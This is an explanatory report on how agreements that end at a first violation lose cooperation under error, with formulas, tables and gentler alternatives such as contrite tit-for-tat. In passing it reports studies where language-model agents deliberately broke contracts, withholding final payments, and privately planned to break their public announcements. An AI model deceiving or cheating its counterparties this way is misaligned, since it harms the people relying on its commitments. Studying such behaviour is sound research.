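# When One Violation Ends the Interaction: The Cost to Long-Term Cooperation and the Ways Agreements Survive a Breach

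## What does it mean for an agreement to end at the first violation?

In game theory and in evolutionary models of social behaviour, an agreement (or commitment) is a prior understanding between agents about how each will act. It may require whoever breaks it to compensate the other side. Suppose two agents agree to cooperate in every round of a long exchange, and after several rounds of cooperation one of them defects once, by accident. In many models of commitment, and under many agreements in practice, the agreement then lapses, the violator may pay compensation, and the two never deal with each other again. The threat of this discourages cheating, but when violations can be mistakes, ending the agreement also destroys relationships that both sides wanted to keep.

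### The donation game

Most of the models discussed below use the donation game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round a player either cooperates, which costs the player an amount c and gives the partner a larger benefit b, or defects, which costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 2 and c = 1, a player earns the following:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
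| **Player defects** | 2 | 0 |

A player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Two self-interested players who meet only once will therefore both defect and earn nothing, although each would have earned 1 if both had cooperated.

Repetition gives the players a reason to behave differently. After each round, another follows with continuation probability ω, so the interaction lasts 1/(1−ω) rounds on average. At ω = 0.9 that is ten rounds, and two players who always cooperate can expect a total payoff of 10 each. At the end of any round, they can expect nine more on average.

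Players also make errors, doing the opposite of what they intended with probability α, the error rate. If both players intend to cooperate, the round passes without a violation only if neither makes an error, which has probability (1−α)². An unintended violation therefore occurs in about one such round in fifty at α = 0.01, and in almost one in five at α = 0.1.

An agreement adds two amounts to the game. The proposer pays an arrangement cost ε to set it up, and two players who both propose share that cost. A player who violates the agreement owes the other a breach compensation δ when it ends. Most of this notation comes from the repeated-game model in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015), which sets ε at 0.25 and δ at 4.

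### The agreement, the cooperation and the interaction

In the round where the accident happens, the violator earns 2 and the partner loses 1. The violator then pays compensation of 4, which leaves the violator at −2 for the round and the partner at 3. What happens next depends on whether the violation has ended the agreement, the cooperation or the interaction itself.

If a violation ends only the agreement, the promise and its penalty no longer apply, but the players keep interacting and can choose freely. They may well cooperate again, since each still gains from it, though neither can claim compensation for a later defection.

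When players follow a strategy called grim trigger, they cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever. This ends their cooperation, but they still meet and could still help each other in every round.

A termination rule goes further and ends the interaction. The players do not meet again, and every later round pays nothing.

Grim trigger and a termination rule are different punishments, even though mutual defection in the donation game gives each player a payoff of zero, the same as ending the interaction. Under grim trigger the players still meet, so they can change their minds, which termination prevents. They also keep making errors. At α = 0.1, two players who both intend to defect will sometimes cooperate by mistake, which gives each of them α(b−c), or 0.1, per round on average. A violator who tries to make amends by cooperating does worse under grim trigger than under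 termination, because each attempt gives the partner 2 while the violator loses 1.

The difference grows when leaving earns its own payoff. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025), either player can leave the game, and both then receive more than they would from mutual defection but less than from mutual cooperation. Two players who can no longer cooperate therefore do better to part than to stay and both defect.

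Papers use the term "grim trigger" in different ways. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a contract clause that ends engagement after a violation, which this report calls a termination rule.

### One-shot commitments and the origin of the rule

The termination rule entered the study of commitment largely as a by-product of modelling a single encounter. Some real encounters do happen only once. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver will make room only if the first commits to moving on rather than staying in the lane. The two will probably never meet again, so a model of their agreement can stop once the manoeuvre is over.

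Han, Pereira and Santos (2012), in *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, built a model of this form. A proposer asks its partner to commit to cooperating and pays the arrangement cost. If the partner refuses, they do not play. If the partner accepts, they play once, and a player who accepted and then defected pays the compensation. The population also contains unconditional cooperators, who accept any proposal; defectors, who refuse; and fake committers, who accept and then defect. With b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 4, the average payoffs to the strategy in each row are:

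| | vs proposer | vs cooperator | vs defector | vs fake committer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | 0.975 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 2.95 |
| **Cooperator** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Defector** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fake committer** | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows why the model needs compensation. Without it, a promise would only help cheats find victims, because a fake committer would earn 2 from a proposer instead of −2, and the proposer would lose 1.05 instead of gaining 2.95.

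In a large population, proposers replace fake committers more readily than the reverse if a proposer's payoffs against both types add up to more than a fake committer's do. With compensation δ, the proposer's sum is (b − c − ε/2) + (δ − c − ε) and the fake committer's is b − δ, so the condition reduces to δ > c + 3ε/4. Compensation must therefore exceed the cost of cooperating by more than three-quarters of the arrangement cost. With these numbers, the threshold is just under 1.04.

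Han and colleagues then let a population of 100 agents evolve. Agents tended to imitate whoever earned more and occasionally switched strategy at random. The population was all proposers 77 percent of the time and all defectors 19 percent of the time. Cooperation spread without repeated meetings, reputation or kinship.

In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) added agents who cooperate when someone proposes a commitment, defect otherwise, and never pay to propose one themselves. Proposers can withstand these free-riders only if the arrangement cost, ε, is below 2(b−c)/3, or about 0.67 in the example. If proposers insist that partners share the cost, the limit rises to 2(b−c). Once compensation is large enough, raising it further hardly increases cooperation.

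The 2013 model also compares agreements with costly punishment, in which a player pays to fine a defector without any prior deal. When the cost of arranging an agreement or punishing a defector was small, punishers needed a fine of about 14 to reach the level of cooperation that proposers reached with much smaller sums. Agreements can also work when some violators don't pay. If the victim collects only with probability p, the average payment pδ has to exceed the threshold. With δ = 4 and ε = 0.25, this requires collection in roughly 30 percent of cases.

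Free-riders were useful in some conditions. In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues allowed different strategies to coexist and found that proposers and honest acceptors settle into a stable mixture in one-shot games. When proposers had to pay before knowing whether the partner would accept, removing the acceptors let defectors take over.

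Reputation, like compensation, can back a promise. *Words are not Wind* (2023) models public commitments together with reputation and reports high cooperation almost wherever the benefit exceeds the combined cost of cooperating and arranging the commitment. In Song and Han's model, commitments had no such backing and players could leave them freely. The option to leave made players more willing to commit, but cooperation fell almost to zero as soon as committing cost anything. It recovered when an institution paid a sufficient reward to players who committed and then cooperated.

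In later work, players still agree, play once and settle up. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020), in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, applied this sequence to firms that gain by adopting different technologies, and added a transfer to the firm that takes the less profitable one. *CoopEval* (2026) also uses payment contracts in its tests of AI agents. The agents decide whether to sign a contract that attaches a payment or a charge to each action, and it takes effect only if all of them sign.

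In a single encounter, the victim loses nothing by stopping after a breach, because there are no later rounds. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues leave apology out of their one-shot games because such games cannot, by definition, contain a restorative mechanism. The one-shot assumption becomes a limitation when an agreement is meant to cover many rounds. A victim who receives 4 in a one-shot game does better than if the partner had been honest, but this is no longer true if the victim also loses nine expected rounds of cooperation, each worth 1. The 2013 paper named repeated games and mistakes as subjects for future work, and the 2015 model took them up by letting players either continue or stop after a breach.

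### Mistaken, deliberate and unavoidable violations

A termination rule ends the agreement after any violation, whatever the cause, yet the cause largely determines whether the relationship was worth keeping. A violation is mistaken if the agent meant to comply but did the opposite, deliberate if the agent broke the agreement because it benefited from doing so, as the fake committer does, and unavoidable if the agent tried to comply but circumstances prevented it. The 2012 model leaves out errors of execution, so a proposer never defects by accident and every violation is deliberate.

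The experiments of Sajja and colleagues also contain unavoidable violations. They simulate a supply contract between a customer and a supplier over eleven weeks of alternating payment and production, with random price changes, spoilage and delivery losses. Only the supplier observes these events. The customer sees payments and finished goods, so a short delivery looks the same whether the ingredients spoiled or the supplier chose not to buy them. A supplier programmed to honour its contract with at least 95 percent probability still violated it in 2.8 percent of games against a compliant customer.

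When AI agents based on language models played these roles, a preliminary analysis of their written reasoning classified 93.6 percent of customers' violations as deliberate, compared with 55.6 percent of suppliers'. The difference is plausible because a customer mostly decides whether to pay, while a supplier also depends on having stock. But the analysis relied on reasoning that the other party never saw.

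Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, separated planned from impulsive violations by having AI agents write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. In the games with the most broken announcements, the private plan already contained the deviation more than 90 percent of the time. The figure was only 4.5 percent for one model, GPT-5.2, in a game where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. The agents could not see each other's private plans, only announcements, actions and payoffs. Shi and colleagues point out that the private plan is itself a self-report and may not reflect the process that produced the action.

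An agent can still use the error rate, α, to estimate how likely it is that a partner's violation was deliberate. Suppose that one agent in ten is a fake committer who always intends to defect, and the rest intend to cooperate. If a partner defects in the first round and α is 0.01, the probability that the partner is a fake committer is about 92 percent. If α is 0.1, it is about 50 percent. A long record of cooperation before the violation would point strongly towards a mistake if cheats always started at once, but some wait. In the supply contracts, customers run by GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid until all the goods had arrived and then withheld the final payment.

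Even with a detailed record, it can be hard to tell which step caused a failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models the transcripts of failed tasks, many of them involving several AI agents, and asked which step had caused the failure. The best score was 52 percent on transcripts averaging nine steps and 39 percent on those averaging 29. Identifying the responsible agent was easier, with best scores of 67 and 82 percent respectively. The models were not asked whether an agent had made the error on purpose, and a transcript of outputs may not show that.

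## How much cooperation is lost when one violation ends everything?

A rule that ends the interaction after any violation has the practical advantage that nobody has to establish the violation's cause, which is often hard to do. But the rule also ends cooperation when the violation was an accident. How much cooperation is lost this way depends mainly on how often the parties err and how long they would otherwise have kept dealing with each other.

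### The expected number of rounds

Suppose two players both intend to cooperate in every round. The probability that neither errs in a given round is Ω = (1−α)². After any round, another follows only if neither player has erred and the interaction would have continued anyway, so the chance of a further round is ωΩ. The first round always takes place, the second takes place with probability ωΩ, the third with probability (ωΩ)², and so on. The expected number of rounds is the sum of these probabilities:

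1 + ωΩ + (ωΩ)² + … = 1/(1−ωΩ)

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues use this formula for the average length of an agreement in their repeated-game model. The count includes the round in which the violation happens. Without errors, Ω is 1 and the formula reduces to the familiar 1/(1−ω). With errors, it gives the following:

| Expected rounds without errors | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
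| 10 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 83.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 333.7 | 47.9 | 5.2 |
| No limit | 500.3 | 50.3 | 5.3 |

At an error rate of 1 percent, a ten-round relationship loses about a round and a half, which the parties might accept to maintain discipline, but a hundred-round relationship loses two-thirds of its length.

The last row gives the cap, 1/(1−Ω), which is the average number of rounds up to and including the first error. The agreement does not last longer than this on average, however long the relationship could have lasted. At α = 0.01, extending the potential relationship from 100 rounds to 1,000 adds only 14 rounds to the agreement's average length. At α = 0.1, it adds a fifth of a round. Reducing errors helps far more. When α is small, the cap is close to 1/(2α), so cutting the error rate to a tenth raises the cap about tenfold.

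If the relationship would have lasted R rounds on average, the share of those rounds that survives is 1/(1 + (R−1)(1−Ω)). Half are lost once R reaches about 51 at α = 0.01, or just over 6 at α = 0.1.

Long relationships lose so much cooperation because a late accident eliminates as many expected rounds as an early one. The continuation probability never changes, so whenever another round is due, the players can expect as many further rounds as they could at the start, which is 100 at ω = 0.99. With errors of 1 percent, an accident cuts such a relationship short about 66 percent of the time, and the players then lose an average of 100 rounds.

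Most of this damage comes from the response to errors rather than the errors themselves. With b = 2, c = 1, ω = 0.9 and α = 0.1, two players who carried on after every error would each earn 9 on average, compared with 10 if nobody ever erred. Under the termination rule they each earn 3.3. The errors therefore lower each player's payoff by 1, and the response to them lowers it by another 5.7. Players who overlooked every violation would attract cheats, so 9 is an upper limit rather than a realistic alternative. Milder punishments fall in between, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a predominant view that unavoidable errors call for more forgiving strategies, at least while errors are rare.

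The cap also limits a benefit of long agreements, which is that the parties pay the arrangement cost only once. At α = 0.1 they can spread that cost over at most 5.3 rounds on average, so a cost of 0.25 is always at least about 0.05 per round. In the simulations of Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, longer interactions generally favoured agents who proposed agreements and apologised for their errors, if play continued after a breach. Where play stopped after a breach and errors were frequent, these agents became less common once the interaction passed a certain length. This fits the formula but does not test it directly, because two agents who both apologise can keep their agreement going through errors.

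### Agreements among many parties

With n parties, a round passes without a violation only if none of them errs, so Ω becomes (1−α)^n. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (Choi and Huhh, 2021) derives the expected length of cooperation for this case. In its model, each member of a group can contribute to a common pool. A contribution costs the member c and produces b, which the group shares equally. The strictest members stop contributing as soon as one contribution is missing, so in a group made up entirely of them, a single mistake ends cooperation.

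Ten parties who each err 1 percent of the time keep about 9.6 of 100 expected rounds, compared with 34 for two parties. Twenty parties keep 5.3, and fifty keep 2.5. The loss depends roughly on the sum of everyone's error rates, so ten parties at 1 percent do about as well as two parties at 5 percent. To keep half of the 100 expected rounds, two parties can each err about once in 200 rounds, but ten parties can each err only about once in 1,000.

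Large groups could avoid some of this loss by excluding only the member who erred. Choi and Huhh's players cannot do this because they see how many members contributed but not which ones, so they can only respond to a missing contribution by withdrawing from everyone.

### The threat of ending as a deterrent

Against these losses stands the purpose of the rule, which is to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose first that nobody errs. A player who always cooperates with a cooperative partner earns (b−c)/(1−ω) in total. A player who defects earns b once and then nothing. Cooperation is at least as good when

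(b−c)/(1−ω) ≥ b, which simplifies to ω ≥ c/b.

With b = 2 and c = 1, a continuation probability of one-half, or an average of two rounds, is enough. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives an equivalent condition for grim trigger. Without errors, the two punishments deter equally well.

Now let the players err, and assume that every round after a defection pays nothing and that the violator owes no compensation. In each round a player who intends to cooperate earns (1−α)(b−c) on average, since either player may fail to deliver. Over the whole agreement this comes to (1−α)(b−c)/(1−ωΩ). A player who deliberately defects receives b if the partner does not err, so (1−α)b on average, and then nothing. The factor (1−α) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

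ω(1−α)² ≥ c/b.

The condition stays the same if would-be defectors also err and sometimes cooperate by accident, as long as α is below one-half.

Errors therefore shorten the relationship and also weaken the reason to cooperate while it lasts. A player who cooperates gives up 1 now to protect the expected payoff from later rounds. With b = 2, c = 1 and ω = 0.9, those rounds are worth 9 if nobody errs, about 7.5 at α = 0.01, 2.7 at α = 0.1 and 1.4 at α = 0.2. Once α exceeds about 0.25, they are worth less than 1, and the threat of ending the agreement no longer deters cheating. Even an honest player then has little to lose by cheating, because an accident would probably end the agreement soon anyway.

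The limit on the error rate is much lower when cooperation is less productive. It is about 14 percent if b is 1.5 times c, and just under 4 percent if b is 1.2 times c. A longer relationship raises it only a little. With b/c = 2, the limit is 29 percent even if the relationship could go on for ever. At most plausible error rates, though, the lost rounds are the larger problem. In the standard example with α = 0.1, the threat still works comfortably, but the players lose 63 percent of their rounds.

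Choi and Huhh's condition for n parties has the same form. It requires ω(1−α)^n to exceed (c − b/n)/(b − b/n). This ratio is the net cost of a contribution to the member who makes it, divided by what the other members gain from it. If the ratio is one-half and ω is 0.9, ten parties can tolerate an error rate of about 5.7 percent, compared with about 25 percent for two parties.

Choi and Huhh also find a benefit in rare mistakes. When nobody errs, strict and tolerant cooperators behave identically, so tolerant ones can become common by chance. Defectors then exploit them, and cooperation collapses. When someone does err, a tolerant newcomer in a strict group goes on contributing after the others have stopped, and loses money. Strict cooperation can therefore resist both tolerant newcomers and defectors, provided that mistakes are rare and the game is very likely to continue.

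This argument supports a strict withdrawal of cooperation better than a termination rule. The tolerant newcomer does worse only because the group keeps meeting after the mistake. If the mistake ends the interaction for everyone, there are no later rounds in which tolerance can lower the newcomer's payoff, so the two types earn the same again.

### Compensation, outside options and intentions

Requiring the violator to pay compensation changes the deterrence condition considerably. When both players intend to cooperate, each is as likely to owe compensation as to receive it, so the payments cancel out on average and restore none of the lost rounds. A deliberate cheat, however, now expects (1−α)(b−δ) instead of (1−α)b. If δ is at least c, this is no more than an honest player earns in a single round, so cheating is no more profitable than cooperating, whatever the error rate and however short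 the relationship.

With δ = 4 and c = 1, the threat of ending the interaction is therefore not needed to deter violations, but accidents still trigger it and the players lose the later rounds. The threat becomes useful again when compensation is small or hard to collect.

The victim's loss depends on whether cooperation would otherwise have survived the next accident. At α = 0.1, if that accident would have ended the agreement, the later rounds would have been worth 3.0 to the victim, so compensation of 4 more than covers the loss. If the two players could have kept cooperating despite their errors, the later rounds would have been worth 8.1, and compensation covers less than half of the loss.

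The calculation also assigns a value of zero to everything after the breach. A party that can find another partner loses less, so ending the interaction does less harm to the victim but is also less of a threat to the violator.

Finally, the rule responds to what a player did, regardless of intent. *Its the thought that counts* (2015) reports experiments with repeated games in which chance sometimes changed the actions people chose. When participants could see what their partners had intended, they cooperated about as much as people in games without errors, and most responded only to intentions. Parties who can see intentions could reserve the threat for deliberate violations and avoid most of the loss calculated above.

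### Errors that cluster

The formula assumes that every pair has the same error rate in every round. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a model of this kind roughly fitted the performance of AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. The tasks came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Agreements that would otherwise continue indefinitely also have a half-life. Half of them have ended after about 34 rounds at α = 0.01, and after just over 3 at α = 0.1.

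Real error rates differ between pairs, which makes the average loss smaller. Suppose half of all pairs never err and the other half err 2 percent of the time, so the average is still 1 percent. With 100 expected rounds, the reliable pairs keep all 100 and the others keep about 20. The average is 60 rounds, compared with 34 if every pair erred 1 percent of the time.

A mixture like this can also look like improvement over time. As unreliable pairs drop out, violations become rarer among those that remain, even if no pair becomes more careful. The same ambiguity arises with AI agents. Later analyses, including one by Ord in 2026, concluded that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same success curve, so the curve alone cannot show whether the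 failure rate declines within individual tasks.

Zhao proposes running the same agent on the same task more than once, because the similarity of the results gives information about how much tasks differ. In METR's data, this method found no clear evidence of a declining failure rate for any model. For five leading models in one data release, it found evidence against a decline, but only under assumptions that could not be tested with the data. A low violation rate among long-standing partners is similarly weak evidence that time has made them more reliable. Observing the same partners across several agreements would provide better evidence.

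*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports an experiment showing that lapses can be spread very unevenly over an interaction. AI agents could take a reward of 1 at any of 20 steps, which ended the episode, or wait until the end for a reward of 2. Across 84,540 episodes, 6.2 percent of agents took the reward at the first step, but the rate then fell to an average of about 0.7 percent per step, and 82.4 percent waited to the end. If the rate had stayed at 6.2 percent, only about 28 percent would have waited.

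The experiment pooled eight older or smaller models, some instructed to act as a child or to crave the reward, so part of this pattern probably reflects the mix of agents. The agents also had no partner and no agreement to break. Still, estimating the error rate from the first step alone would have greatly overstated how many episodes would end early.

Errors can also cluster because one leads to another. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate a model was at its hundredth turn. Larger models had the same problem, but recent models that reason before they answer did not.

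If partners in an agreement behaved like the affected models, a first violation would suggest that more were likely. The rounds lost by ending the interaction would then be worth less than the formula assumes.

The parties' errors may also coincide. The expression (1−α)² treats them as independent, but if two parties always err in the same round, about half as many rounds contain a violation. At α = 0.01 and 100 expected rounds, they keep 50 rounds instead of 34. Ten parties whose errors always coincide also keep 50, instead of 9.6. The difference is greater in larger groups because independent errors end their cooperation sooner.

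AI agents built on similar models may well share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, especially if they share a developer or an architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. These results cannot simply replace the independence assumption in the formula. Giving the same wrong answer is different from failing in the same round, and a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, whatever their methods.

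## Would a milder response deter violations just as well?

In the standard example, with b = 2, c = 1, ω = 0.9 and an error rate of 10 percent, a player who tries to defect saves 0.8 on average in that round, because one attempt in ten fails. The attempt also raises the chance of a violation from 19 to 91 percent. If every violation ends the interaction and nobody pays compensation, the attempt reduces the player's later payoffs by about 2.2 on average. This loss is more than two and a half times as large as it needs to be to deter defection, and honest players also suffer the excess whenever an accidental violation ends the interaction.

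### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Economists first studied this problem in price-fixing cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not what the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated by producing more, or only that demand was weak.

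The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes this costly return to competition more likely. The agreement holds if the expected loss outweighs the immediate gain.

In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but still respond to low prices with a price war, because if they ignored them, each firm could overproduce without risk and would start to do so. While the price war lasts, no firm gains by restricting its output alone.

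Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5 percent chance each week of falling below the trigger, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel then breaks down about once a year and spends a fifth of its time in price wars. These values are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s. The recurring price wars help sustain the collusion, though an outside observer might take them for failed attempts at it.

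Since honest parties will sometimes be punished, making the punishment harsher than necessary only adds to their losses. Green and Porter note that the most profitable cartel of this kind gives up some profit in normal periods to reduce the temptation to cheat, which allows shorter or rarer price wars.

### The smallest punishment that deters

We can calculate the unavoidable part of the loss for a repeated partnership in which both sides suffer the same punishment. Let u be what each player earns in a round when both intend to cooperate, and g the gain from cheating in one round. A bad signal, such as a violation, appears with probability p when nobody cheats and is L times as likely when one player does. Suppose a bad signal reduces each player's expected earnings from later rounds by X.

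Cheating raises the probability of the bad signal from p to Lp, so the punishment deters only if (L−1)pX is at least g. Honest players trigger the same punishment with probability p, which costs them pX per round on average. That cost is therefore at least g/(L−1), and the best average payoff they can reach is

u − g/(L−1).

In the example, u is 0.9 and g is 0.8. A violation is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8, times as likely after cheating, so the best average payoff is 0.9 − 0.8/3.8, or about 0.69 per potential round. Always ending the interaction yields 0.33. (A potential round is one that would have taken place if no violation had ended the interaction, so both figures are total payoffs divided by ten.)

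One way to reach 0.69 is to end the interaction after only some violations, chosen at random. If each violation ends it with probability q, a pair that intends to cooperate earns V = 0.9/(0.1 + 0.171q) in total. An attempt to cheat raises the chance of a violation by 0.72, so it reduces later payoffs by 0.9 × 0.72 × qV. That loss equals the 0.8 gained by cheating when q is about 0.18. The interaction then lasts 7.7 rounds on average instead of 3.7, and cheating still brings no net gain.

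The share of violations that must end the interaction depends on the error rate and on how long the relationship could last:

| Expected rounds without errors | Error rate | Share of violations that must end the interaction | Payoff per potential round at that share | Payoff if every violation ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 12% | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 18% | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 40% | 0.35 | 0.19 |
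| 100 | 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.97 | 0.33 |

The last row has the largest gain. In a long relationship, each player has so much to lose that a 1 percent risk of losing it is enough to deter violations, and the players keep nearly everything that a strict rule would destroy. With ten expected rounds, the players need the full strict rule only when the error rate is close to 25 percent, where even that rule stops deterring violations.

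This calculation assumes that both players see the same random draw, such as a public coin toss or a number from a source that neither controls. If the victim made the draw in private, nobody else could check the result, and the victim would always prefer to report that the relationship could continue, because ending it would forfeit almost 7 in expected later payoffs. A player who expected this would no longer be deterred from cheating. Even after a public draw, the players might agree to ignore a result that ends the relationship, as they might with any threat that hurts both sides.

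A fixed period of punishment avoids the draw. Suppose that after any violation both players defect for a set number of rounds and then return to cooperation, much as Green and Porter's firms do. In the example, two rounds of defection are slightly too few to deter violations, and three are enough. With three, the players average 0.65 per potential round, compared with 0.40 under grim trigger. The average is a little below 0.69 because punishment comes in whole rounds, and three is more than deterrence requires.

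### Better evidence allows milder punishment

The bound depends on L, so players can also reduce their losses by reserving punishment for stronger evidence. In the example, two honest players both defect by accident in 1 percent of rounds. When one player tries to cheat, a double defection becomes nine times as likely, at 9 percent, while a single defection becomes about 4.6 times as likely. If players always end the interaction after a double defection, they need to end it after only about 6 percent of single defections, and they average 0.76.

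Waiting can improve the evidence too. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes that have the same effect when partners can observe each other perfectly: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and faster reporting of results. Under imperfect observation, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder when the interest rate is already low.

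Faster reporting can do harm. Suppose that two players learn what happened only after every second round, and that they consider ending the interaction only if both rounds contained a violation. This happens in 3.6 percent of cases when both players are honest, and in 17.3 percent when one of them tries to cheat once. Ending the interaction in about 92 percent of the cases with two violations deters cheating, and the players average 0.79. With immediate reports the scheme would fail, because a player who knew that the first round contained no violation could cheat in the second without risk.

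### Making only the violator pay

Green and Porter's firms cannot punish a suspected cheat separately, since a price war hurts them all. Partners who can tell whose action caused a bad outcome can punish that partner alone. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) considers games in which one player's deviation leaves different statistical traces from another's. Under this condition, sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. The fixed loss of g/(L−1) then disappears in the limit.

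The gain comes from moving value between the players instead of destroying it. When a punishment leaves the violator 2 worse off and the victim 1 better off, the pair loses 1 in total, compared with 2 for a lost round of cooperation. A direct payment, such as compensation or a paid apology, need not destroy any value.

Players in the donation game see who defected, so they can punish in this way without payments or a formal agreement, and several well-known strategies do. The table shows what happens when two players with the same strategy are cooperating and one defects by mistake in round 1, with no later errors. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and the move of the player who made the mistake comes first.

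| Strategy of both players | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Generous tit-for-tat, if the victim forgives at once | D, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| Forgiver, with players taking turns | D, D | D, C | C, C | C, C |

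**Tit-for-tat** cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the second tournament's original programs 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the runs. But that tournament had no random errors in players' moves. When such errors occur, one mistake sets two tit-for-tat players alternating between cooperation and defection, each earning 0.5 per round instead of 1, until another error interrupts the pattern. Otto Borufsen's program, which won most of the other runs, resembled tit-for-tat but had a routine for escaping this pattern.

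**Generous tit-for-tat** cooperates when the other player has cooperated and forgives a defection with probability s. If the victim retaliates, the other player may forgive in turn, so the exchange stops after (1−s)/s retaliations on average. The philosopher Patrick Grim summarises a 1992 evolutionary model by Nowak and Sigmund in which this strategy, rather than plain tit-for-tat, prevailed once players made random errors.

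Players who forgive too often give their partners a reason to defect. Defecting saves a player c now and lowers the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by (1−s)(1−2α), so a player gains nothing by defecting as long as ω(1−s)(1−2α)b is at least c. In the example, players can forgive up to about 31 percent of defections, and two players who forgive at that rate average 0.80 per potential round.

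**Contrite tit-for-tat** differs in how it treats a player's own mistakes. A player who defects without provocation keeps cooperating while the other retaliates once, and then both return to cooperation. The violator earns 2 and then −1, while the victim earns −1 and then 2, so each earns 1 over the two rounds instead of the 2 they would have earned by cooperating. In the example, two contrite players average 0.84, and neither gains by cheating. However, both must know who was at fault. If the victim misread a cooperative move as a defection and retaliates, the other player, having done nothing wrong, will retaliate in turn.

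**Win-stay lose-shift**, also called Pavlov, repeats a move that earned a good payoff and changes one that earned a bad payoff. After a mistaken defection, the violator therefore defects again and the victim switches to defection. Both then do badly and return to cooperation. This single round of mutual defection repairs the relationship, but it is also the only punishment. Without errors, it deters violations only if ω(b−c) exceeds c, which is impossible when b is only twice c. Against a player who always defects, win-stay lose-shift cooperates every second round and gets nothing in return.

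Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared these three repairs in tournaments, simulations of changing populations and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat did very well when the other players had not adapted to errors. When they had, contrite tit-for-tat did better still, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Pavlov was not robust. The payoffs in the example fit this ranking:

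| Response to a violation | Payoff per potential round | Does it deter cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| End the interaction every time | 0.33 | Yes |
| Grim trigger | 0.40 | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.64 | Yes |
| Both defect for three rounds | 0.65 | Yes |
| End the interaction after 18 percent of violations | 0.69 | Yes |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0.77 | No |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 31 percent | 0.80 | Yes |
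| Contrite tit-for-tat | 0.84 | Yes |
| Ignore every violation | 0.90 | No |

A player can also forgive based on evidence instead of at random. *Accident or intention* describes programs that build a model of the other player's behaviour. When a move doesn't fit the model, they wait to see whether the change persists before they treat it as deliberate. In a 2005 competition with random errors, the best of these programs came third among 165 entries. The two that beat it relied on large numbers of accomplice programs that gave them points.

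### When players take turns

**Forgiver** comes from a model in which players move alternately, as people often do when they exchange favours. It cooperates after cooperation and defects once after a defection, then tries to cooperate again even if the other player has defected a second time. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared it with 25 other simple strategies, which together cover every rule that needs at most two internal states.

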